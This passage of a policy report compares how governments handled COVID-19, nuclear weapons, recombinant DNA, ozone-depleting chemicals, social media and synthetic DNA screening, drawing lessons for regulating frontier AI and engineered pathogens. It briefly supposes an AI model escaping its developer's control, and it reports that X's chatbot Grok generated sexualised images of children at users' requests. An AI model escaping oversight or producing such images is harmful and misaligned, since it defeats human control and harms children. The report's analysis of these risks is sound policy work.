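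This result conflicts less with what Bollyky and colleagues found than it appears to, because the two studies measured different things. Trust between people, which had the strongest association with infections in Bollyky and colleagues' study, is not an attitude to government. One of Gisselquist and Vaccaro's two measures of legitimacy covers political violence and transparency as well as public confidence.

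They also found that more legitimate states imposed milder restrictions. This would fit Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, since a trusted government may be able to rely more on advice and less on orders. But the data cover only which rules governments adopted, not whether anyone obeyed them.

Capable states were often slow to act. Papua New Guinea cancelled public events 24 days before its fifth confirmed case, while the United States did so 45 days after its fifth. Weak governments may have acted early because they knew their hospitals could not cope. The virus also reached many of them later, after they had seen what it did elsewhere.

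Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, used excess deaths up to September 2021, which help capture deaths that governments hid or failed to count. On average, relatively democratic countries reported 116 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and autocratic ones only 39. But an estimated 152 more per 100,000 went unreported in the autocracies, compared with 51 in the democracies. This brings the totals to about 167 in democracies and 191 in autocracies.

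Knutsen and Kolvani measured state capacity mainly by experts' ratings of whether officials do their jobs rigorously and impartially. After adjusting for age, income and other factors, moving from the lowest rating (Libya's) to the highest (Denmark's) was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. No government could improve that much in a few years. If the relationship is a straight line, a tenth of that improvement would be associated with 32 fewer excess deaths per 100,000, or about 19,000 fewer in a country of 60 million.

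They found much the same with Hanson and Sigman's index of state capacity, but only after similar adjustments. Their main measure is close to a measure of corruption, because it covers nepotism and favouritism. Bollyky and colleagues had also linked corruption to infections, so the two studies agree more than they seem to.

Capacity and democracy appeared to work best together. Greater capacity clearly went with fewer deaths only in countries at least about as democratic as Iraq or Pakistan. Democracy went with fewer deaths only where administration was at least about as good as Mexico's or Poland's. A capable autocracy may hide the deaths it counts, and a weak democracy may be unable to count them accurately even if it is willing to publish the figures. These results call for caution because *The Economist*, which produced the excess-death estimates, used democracy ratings to help fill in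 missing figures. The estimates are therefore not fully independent of what Knutsen and Kolvani were testing.

### Fifty states under one federal government

Comparing American states avoids some of the problems of comparing countries, since the states share a federal government and count deaths in similar ways. In *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses*, Auerbach, Lerner and Ridge (2024) found that more capable states had fewer excess deaths between April and December 2020 and vaccinated people faster in early 2021. After they accounted for capacity, having a Republican governor made no significant difference.

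States with more rules such as school closures and stay-at-home orders did not have significantly fewer deaths overall. The rules were associated with fewer deaths only in states with high capacity. Among states that adopted all five rules studied, the predicted excess death rate was 8 percentage points lower in high-capacity states than in the rest. For instance, Mississippi and West Virginia both adopted all five, but deaths rose 13.8% above normal in Mississippi and 4.6% in West Virginia, which ranks much higher for capacity. Chance could still explain the pattern, since the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.07) and there are only 50 states.

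A bigger problem is how Auerbach and colleagues measured capacity. They inferred it from outcomes that every state presumably wants, including low murder rates, high literacy, low poverty and low infant mortality. Such an index may reflect people's prosperity and health as much as the quality of their government, and poor people in bad health were more likely to die of COVID-19 under any government. Auerbach and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for each state's wealth and for a federal index of social vulnerability, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

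### Second thoughts about preparedness scores

The preparedness index became a better guide to death rates as the pandemic went on. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the major EU countries and Britain, higher scores at first went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, traced much of the early result to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

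Ledesma and colleagues corrected the death figures and adjusted them for age and income. A 10% higher score was then associated with a death rate about 16% lower 100 days after a country's first reported case and about 10% lower after 300 days, although the 300-day result was of borderline statistical significance.

More recent work has made the benefit look less certain again. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly faded when Jang and colleagues separated advanced economies from emerging ones. A high score may therefore largely reflect that a country is rich and well run. If so, a poor country could not expect the same results just from writing better emergency plans.

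But splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect. *Democracy’s crisis advantage seems conditional*, a 2026 study with a larger sample, found that greater preparedness was associated with lower excess mortality in 134 non-island places, even after adjusting for income. It found no such link among 29 islands. One plausible reason is that islands can keep a virus out by closing their borders, regardless of how good their laboratories are.

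Preparedness may also protect other health services. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, compared childhood vaccination in 191 countries before and during the pandemic. Average coverage fell from 86.3% before the pandemic to 82.2% in 2021 in countries that scored below 57 out of 100 for preparedness, but only from 92.9% to 92.2% in those that scored higher. After adjustments, they estimate that high preparedness prevented a loss of about 0.9 percentage points a year. They chose 57 because it was the lowest score at which they could detect a benefit, and 19 of the 22 countries above it had high incomes, so the benefit may again come partly from wealth.

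In Jang and colleagues' analysis of 2021, the parts of preparedness most strongly linked to fewer deaths were early detection and a country's "risk environment", which includes how stable and well governed it is. Health system capacity had a weaker link. A country with plenty of hospital beds can still run out of them if it notices an outbreak too late.

### Able units inside struggling governments

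National averages also hide large differences within a single government. The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, aiming to have vaccine doses ready by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, and Gustave Perna, an army general, led it. They backed six vaccines based on three technologies, and paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had finished. This risked wasting money on vaccines that failed, but meant that any successful vaccine would be ready months sooner.

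Backing several vaccines raises the chance that at least one will work. If each of six has an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 95% (1 − 0.6⁶). Using three technologies made it less likely that all six would fail for the same reason. US regulators authorised vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna in December 2020. Pfizer had developed its vaccine without the programme's research money, though it had an advance order worth $1.95 billion.

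Delivery went much less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. The federal government had planned the shipping in detail but left most of the vaccination to state health departments, many of which were short of staff and money.

Britain had a similar contrast. Its Vaccine Taskforce, chaired by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported directly to the prime minister. By the end of 2020 it had arranged to buy 357 million doses from seven developers, and on 8 December Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial. England's Test and Trace service had a budget of £37 billion over two years, but in March 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence that it had made a measurable difference to the pandemic.

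The taskforce had the easier job in one important respect, because it dealt with a few companies that wanted to sell to it, and its staff understood the companies' business. Test and Trace had to find millions of strangers and persuade them to stay at home, which often meant losing wages.

These cases support Pahlka's argument that governments can move fast when they hire experts and let them avoid the usual procedures. But avoiding procedures also has drawbacks. When Britain relaxed its purchasing rules to buy protective equipment, officials gave priority to suppliers whom politicians and senior officials had recommended, and the High Court ruled in 2022 that this "VIP lane" was unlawful.

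The new capacity did not last either. Britain folded the Vaccine Taskforce into other bodies in 2022. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna had produced.

### Britain's plan for a different disease

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, explained in its first report (July 2024) why a country with such a high score was so badly prepared. The government had planned for the wrong pandemic, because its only strategy, dating from 2011, was for influenza. Officials had focused more on coping with a large number of deaths than on stopping the disease from spreading. Responsibility was divided among so many bodies that Hallett called the system labyrinthine. Ministers heard too narrow a range of advice and did not challenge it enough.

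The government had also run an exercise in 2016 that simulated a severe influenza outbreak. It exposed serious weaknesses, but officials had not acted on many of the lessons by 2020. An index that gives credit for plans and exercises could easily fail to reflect this, since it is easier to check that a country has a plan than to find out whether the plan would work. The inquiry recommended a full national exercise at least every three years and an independent body to assess the country's readiness.

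The inquiry's second report (November 2025) concluded that governments across the UK had done too little, too late. It cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it is so large because infections in Britain were doubling roughly every three days in March 2020, which means a fivefold increase in a week.

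### What South Korea learned from MERS

In 2015, before COVID-19, South Korea mishandled an outbreak of MERS, a more lethal coronavirus that infected 186 people there and killed 38. For more than two weeks, the government refused to name the hospitals where people had caught it, which angered the public and made those hospitals harder to avoid.

Legislators then gave health investigators access to infected people's phone locations, card payments and security camera footage, and required the government to publish where those people had been. Another reform let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In late January 2020, when South Korea had only a few confirmed cases of COVID-19, officials asked companies to develop tests and approved one about a week later. The country reported about 5,600 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, a per-person death rate less than a twentieth of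 that in the United States.

South Koreans did not have unusually high trust in their government before the pandemic, so the country's success suggests that capacity can partly make up for a lack of trust. It also shows that a government can build the capacity for a particular task within five years. But a frightening and fairly small earlier outbreak had persuaded South Korean politicians to act, and other countries may not get a warning that does so little harm.

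South Korea's contact tracing came with a serious loss of privacy. Local governments published patients' movements in such detail that strangers could sometimes identify them, and in March 2020 South Korea's human rights commission objected that the details went further than necessary. In May, after an outbreak linked to nightclubs in Seoul, some of them popular with gay men, the authorities collected phone data on about 10,000 people who had been nearby. Many feared that the surveillance used for tracing would expose them, and they stayed away from testing centres until officials offered anonymous tests.

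### What epidemics do to later trust

Poor handling of an epidemic can reduce trust for decades. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka, 2020) uses Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in some 140 countries from 2006 to 2018. It compares people who lived through epidemics between the ages of 18 and 25, when political attitudes tend to form, with people who did not. Those with the greatest exposure were about 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to express confidence in their government, its leader and the honesty of elections.

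The effect came mostly from people who had experienced an epidemic under a weak government. They also had less confidence in the health system, which suggests that governments' responses contributed to the effect. Aksoy and his colleagues report that weak governments were also slower to respond to COVID-19. Here "weak" means lacking unity and political support more than lacking administrative capacity, so the finding does not contradict Gisselquist and Vaccaro.

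All the surveys came before COVID-19, so a lasting loss of trust among people who were young in 2020 is still a prediction, but one short-term effect is well documented. In May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven 260 miles from London during the lockdown. *The Cummings effect* (Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright, 2020) found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic then fell sharply in England but not in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments. People had apparently noticed that the rule did not seem to apply to someone powerful, which Levi's theory predicts would make them less willing to obey it.

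### What carries over to AI and engineered pathogens

Bollyky and colleagues' findings on trust are of little help in judging whether a government can regulate frontier AI. If trust reduced infections, it did so by getting millions of people to change their daily behaviour, whereas a law on frontier AI applies to only a few companies.

The vaccine programmes are a closer comparison, because they also dealt with a few technically advanced companies. They suggest that a government with serious weaknesses elsewhere can build an excellent specialist team if it provides money, authority and experts who understand the industry. But the comparison may make governing AI look easier than it is, because vaccine makers wanted government orders and AI companies may not want government inspections.

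Britain planned for an influenza pandemic and then faced a coronavirus. Similarly, a government might prepare carefully for AI-assisted cyberattacks and then face a model that escapes its developer's control. Early detection should matter at least as much for AI as it did for the virus, since software can spread faster than any disease. A regulator that relies on companies to report incidents has the same problem as researchers who relied on autocracies to report deaths, because those with the best information may have reasons to hide it.

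Before anyone releases an engineered pathogen, a government mainly has to oversee laboratories and their suppliers, which requires little of the general public. After a release, nearly everything about COVID-19 becomes relevant, including trust, though the exact percentages would probably not carry over. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed about 3 or 4 of every 1,000 people it infected. If a pathogen killed 300 of every 1,000, fear might make people stay at home whatever they thought of the government, and the harder task could be persuading nurses, lorry drivers and power station staff to keep going to work. The evidence on such extreme cases is thin. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 review of resilience to global catastrophes, found that most of the relevant studies of biological risk were about COVID-19.

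The response to an AI emergency could also depend on public trust. If an attack shut down banks or electricity supplies for a week, officials would have to persuade people that their savings were safe and that they did not need to empty the shops, possibly while realistic fake videos of ministers circulated online.

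## How governments handled earlier fast-moving technologies

A pandemic forces a government to act within weeks, while a new technology usually allows it years but keeps changing in the meantime. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while the law, if anything, is slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked and agencies and courts work slowly. This mismatch, known as the pacing problem, leaves some technologies under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. If a technology changes substantially every two years and a rule takes four years to write, the technology will have changed twice by the time the rule is finished.

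Faster lawmaking would solve only part of the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom possible. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favoring technologies and policies that people can cheaply correct after a mistake.

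*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that Collingridge's dilemma is real but argues that history refutes its bleakest version. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. For example, a new type of factory may emit a pollutant that doctors already understand, so a government can limit the pollutant without understanding the factory. Rules for such risks usually start late and then catch up. The article adds that this counts as success only if nature can recover in the meantime, which is a poor assumption for a contagious pathogen.

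### Nuclear technology

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, just over a year after the test. The act gave a new civilian agency ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb and of the plants that made it. People who revealed atomic secrets intending to harm the country could face the death penalty.

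The US government could move fast because it had built the technology itself. The wartime atomic bomb project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, so most of the experts already worked for the government or its contractors. But national law could not preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the project, and Britain tested one in 1952.

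International control took much longer. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned the most dangerous nuclear facilities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that writers on AI have drawn from this. One is that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

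The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares five international security agreements, the agency can inspect facilities and report violations to the UN Security Council.

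Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make, which gives inspectors a good chokepoint to watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb. Only about 0.71% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so even a perfect process would need about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium. Real plants need more, along with equipment that few companies make. Plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it. A small group is very unlikely to manage either route in secret.

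In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they mostly checked sites the government had declared. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty also left its most powerful members armed, and the world still has about 12,000 warheads. It has therefore done much more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than to reduce the danger from the states that own them.

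Rules for civilian nuclear power may instead be too strict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power as a success because a few competent operators run the plants and build in several layers of protection. It puts the eventual death toll of the 1986 Chernobyl accident at about 4,000, and notes that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The comparison lends some support to Winter and Bullock's view that excessive rules on nuclear power have caused deaths.

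### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics, and in September 1973 they published a letter asking for an official study. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 and agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than three years after the letter.

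The guidelines set four levels of laboratory protection and matched them to the estimated danger of each experiment. They also required some researchers to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Under these rules, scientists could still do most of the experiments they wanted, though a few remained forbidden.

Congress considered several bills on the subject and passed none. Institutions had to follow the guidelines to get NIH money, while private companies followed them voluntarily. After Martin Cline of the University of California gave two patients abroad an experimental gene treatment in 1980 without the necessary approval, NIH withdrew some of his grants.

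NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. By 1982 Americans could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria. No outbreak is known to have come from this research, but that is weak evidence that the rules prevented one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that experts had no sound way to estimate the odds of disaster, so their safety review may have been largely ceremonial, and the absence of a known outbreak may just have been luck.

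Control through grants also worked only on people who wanted the grants, so NIH could restrain careless scientists but not a government that wanted a weapon. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. It then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Chemists had considered CFCs unusually safe because they don't burn or poison people. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists CFCs among the cases where scientists discovered a new way a product could cause harm after it was in wide use. Governments usually act more slowly in such cases, because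 honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with lobbying.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers could comply easily because pump sprays and other propellants worked well and often cost less. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak.

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The protocol took effect in 1989 and at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Governments tightened it as evidence accumulated and substitutes improved. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

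The CFC industry was highly concentrated, with the American company DuPont making about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont opposed early controls but supported international limits from 1986, when it could expect to profit from selling substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out costly. Richer members have paid more than $4 billion to help poorer ones comply, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

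Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The main substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

Enforcement still mattered thirty years later. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists used data from air-monitoring stations hundreds of miles away to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Only the Chinese state could close the factories there. The authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

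### Social media

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. It generally protects a website from being sued as the publisher of what its users post. Masnick and Beadon say in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, that its main benefit is letting courts throw out weak cases before a company spends heavily on lawyers. Congress could not have foreseen companies with billions of users and software that chooses what each of them sees. In Collingridge's terms, it acted early, when it knew little, and helped create an industry that was later hard to change. But in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued, which Masnick thinks removes the law's main benefit.

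Europe started with privacy. In 2007 Facebook angered users by telling their friends what they had bought on other sites. The EU's data protection law then dated from 1995, and its replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), did not take effect until May 2018.

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counts €7.1 billion in fines across Europe by January 2026, and nine of the ten largest fell on big technology companies. Ireland, where many of these companies have their European headquarters, has imposed more than any other country. The Irish regulator had collected only about €20 million of its €4.04 billion in fines by April 2026, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. Under Irish law, a fine is payable only after a court confirms it, and nothing is due during an appeal. By September, after a new fine on Google, The Irish Times' *Why it may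 take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the Irish total at about €4.5 billion, with still barely €20 million paid.

Delay makes a fine cheaper. If a company can earn 5% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, paying €1 billion seven years late is like paying about €710 million today. The fines are also small relative to the companies' income. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is contesting €2.8 billion in fines in Ireland. That equals about ten days of its Irish arm's 2025 revenue, based on the accounts in The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). Meta has set aside €4 billion for possible fines, so it evidently takes them seriously, but they are unlikely to change how it makes money.

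Orders to change a service may therefore matter more than fines, but courts can block these orders too. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending data transfers to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). Appeals like this one protect companies from arbitrary officials, and a state kept in check by its courts needs them, but they also let a rich company go several years without having to change much.

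The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is broader than the GDPR. It requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission has supervised the largest platforms under the DSA since 2023. By early December 2026, it had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. It fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. In 2026, it fined two online shops, Temu €200 million in May and AliExpress €550 million in July (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*).

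The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than penalties. It has secured some improvements, including one from Meta after a 31-month case. On 30 November 2026, it legally bound Meta to its promise to let Europeans report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports.

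Three days later the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, some of which use AI to impersonate famous people. Meta had named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual reports, but the risk had stayed much the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. Requiring a company to report its risks evidently does not ensure that it reduces them.

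New features can also cause harm before regulators act. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that the Act's existing rules on risk should have helped to prevent this. If this is right, weak enforcement was more to blame than an outdated law.

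American states got results through lawsuits. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, and 29 states sued in 2023. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). The sum is about a month of Meta's worldwide revenue. Under the proposed settlement, Meta would also cap children's daily use, stop notifications during school hours and check ages more strictly. Eunews (2026) reports that 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts had moved faster than the EU. The Commission answered that it had reached similar preliminary conclusions in two years, though these do not legally require Meta to change anything.

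Twenty-two years after Facebook launched, legislators are still debating who should be allowed to use social media. The US House of Representatives passed a bill on children's online safety in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that a competing Senate measure puts its future in doubt. In September, the European Commission proposed barring children under 13 from social media and making 15 the minimum age for an independent account, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*.

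### The four cases side by side

| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm to binding rules | 1 year to a US law, 25 to a treaty in force | Under 3 years | 4 years to the US spray-can ban, 15 to a treaty in force | More than 10 years to the GDPR |
| Who held the expertise | Government and its contractors | University scientists, many with public grants | Chemical companies and independent scientists | Mostly the companies |
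| Chokepoint | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Research grants | A few manufacturers | A few platforms, well able to fight in court |
| Visibility of the harm | Obvious after Hiroshima | None observed | Invisible to the eye but measurable | Visible, though its causes and extent are disputed |
| Cheap substitute | No | Weakened bacteria | Yes, for spray cans first and other uses later | None that earns as much |
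| How well the rules worked | Nine nuclear states, far fewer than feared | No known outbreak, perhaps through luck | About 99% phased out | Slow, with some changes to services |

*The dates run from the first bomb test in 1945, the scientists' letter in 1973, the CFC warning in 1974 and the outcry over Facebook in 2007.*

### Does containment almost always fail?

Suleyman argues that containing a technology almost always fails. The four cases fit this claim better if containment means stopping a technology from spreading than if it means preventing the disaster people feared as it spreads. By the first standard, the ozone case is the only clear success and the nuclear case is a partial one, since recombinant DNA spread to laboratories everywhere and social media reached billions of people. By the second, recombinant DNA may also count as a success, and nuclear weapons count so far.

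Suleyman could reply that CFCs were a group of products with a few main uses, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and no society has permanently held back one of those. None of the four cases refutes this. But governments protected the ozone layer by banning particular chemicals and leaving the rest of the chemical industry alone. A government might similarly contain a dangerous use of AI, or a method for making pathogens, while the wider technology spreads. This works only if officials can tell the dangerous part from the rest, which was easy with CFCs and is much harder with a general AI model.

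### Strong states, or few producers and cheap substitutes?

Public trust seems to have mattered little. The United States banned CFC spray cans in 1978, when Americans' trust in the federal government had already fallen sharply. The Soviet Union, whose citizens could not vote their government out, joined both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. In each success, the rules mainly bound a small number of companies, laboratories or governments, and most people had to do little more than switch products such as deodorant.

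State capacity mattered more, though governments needed it only in narrow fields. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid for small ozone offices in poor countries, so those countries could meet their obligations even if other parts of their governments worked badly. But a powerful government or agency backed each set of rules. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. NIH could cut off grants, and China could close illegal factories.

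Having few producers helped governments control earlier technologies, but social media has few producers too, and the EU and the United States are hardly weak states. One difference is how much the regulated parties lost by complying. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and biologists could continue their careers. A platform that removes scam advertisements or reduces the time teenagers spend online loses income, and it has the money to contest every order. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the harm from social media depends heavily on how people use it, so regulators have to monitor behaviour as well as products, and limits on behaviour can threaten people's liberty.

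The small number of leading frontier AI companies is therefore only partly reassuring, because they resemble Meta rather than DuPont unless they can earn as much from a safer product.

### How other cases could change the picture

Four cases cannot prove a rule, and several explanations fit all four equally well. Even if each of the first five rows of the table had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and these cases cover at most four. The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember a technology because governments either handled it impressively or failed to.

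Governments would look better if this comparison included civil aviation, which has become steadily safer for decades under detailed rules, and much worse if it included fossil fuels. Scientists have understood for more than a century how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but most countries still depend on coal, oil or gas, which have many producers and, until recently, had few cheap substitutes.

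Leaded petrol is the most awkward case, because governments took about fifty years to act even though it had a dominant supplier and a known substitute. In 1924, five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. One company, Ethyl, dominated the American business, and engineers already knew that alcohol could do the same job in an engine. Yet a government committee found no good grounds for a ban in 1926, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research on whether lead was safe. American regulators began to cut lead in petrol only in the 1970s, after independent scientists had challenged that research. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

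## Governing engineered biology: the screening of synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA should be easier for governments to regulate than leaded petrol was. Manufacturers, security officials and politicians from both main US parties accept that someone could misuse it and broadly agree that suppliers should check orders and customers. Even so, the US government took almost 20 years to turn an expert recommendation into an enforceable rule, and the rule covers only part of the market.

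### Why made-to-order DNA is a chokepoint

Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. They send a company the sequence of nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) they want, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Nearly all of these orders are harmless, and many help researchers develop vaccines and drugs. But in 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, in New York, reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from a live virus.

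AI could help someone design a dangerous sequence, but the design cannot infect anyone until someone makes the molecule. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore treats DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and having one. It is uncertain how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory. Homeland Security Newswire summarises an analysis of a 2025 trial in which language models often gave novices wrong advice, though models have improved a great deal since.

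To screen an order, a supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, its staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Benchtop synthesizers make screening harder to enforce because they let customers make DNA in their own laboratories. A regulator can watch a limited number of suppliers, but would find it much harder to watch every laboratory that owns a machine. Screening may therefore not happen unless it is built into the machine.

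### Companies screened first

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American rules back to the DNA synthesis companies. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first to screen, agreed to try out screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA by post, which embarrassed the industry. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to reduce misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation. They had reason to worry about badly drafted rules, because a 2004 law that made it a serious crime to synthesise smallpox without permission defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the vaccine.

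In December 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended mandatory common standards for screening, and that federal funding depend on buying from suppliers that met those standards. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to build a regulator. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also argued for voluntary guidelines because regulations are slow to write and hard to change.

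The companies had trouble agreeing on a standard. In 2009 two of the largest proposed a fully automated check that was faster and cheaper than having experts review each match. Critics thought it less thorough, and its proponents dropped it within months. That November, five firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promised to screen every order, have experts review possible matches, verify customers and keep records for eight years. The US health department published similar voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2015 study found widespread compliance.

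This is a respectable record for self-regulation, but it became harder to sustain as the price of DNA fell and the cost of expert review did not. If review added $5 to the average order, it would add 1% to a $500 order but 10% if the same DNA later cost $50, so a competitor that skipped it could charge noticeably less.

### A framework, an order and a missed deadline

Officials began to review the guidance in 2018, let the review lapse, restarted it in 2020 and finished in October 2023. That month President Biden, in an executive order on AI, told the White House science office to go further. The resulting framework, completed in September 2024, required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed it. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, its first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025 and a stricter one on 13 October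 2026.

Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. Biden's order had told the standards agency NIST to write specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests of the system, but neither had delivered them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to start, Trump signed his own order. He gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and asked for stronger enforcement. He also called for a strategy, due that November, to extend screening beyond federally funded research. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that neither the new framework nor the strategy had appeared.

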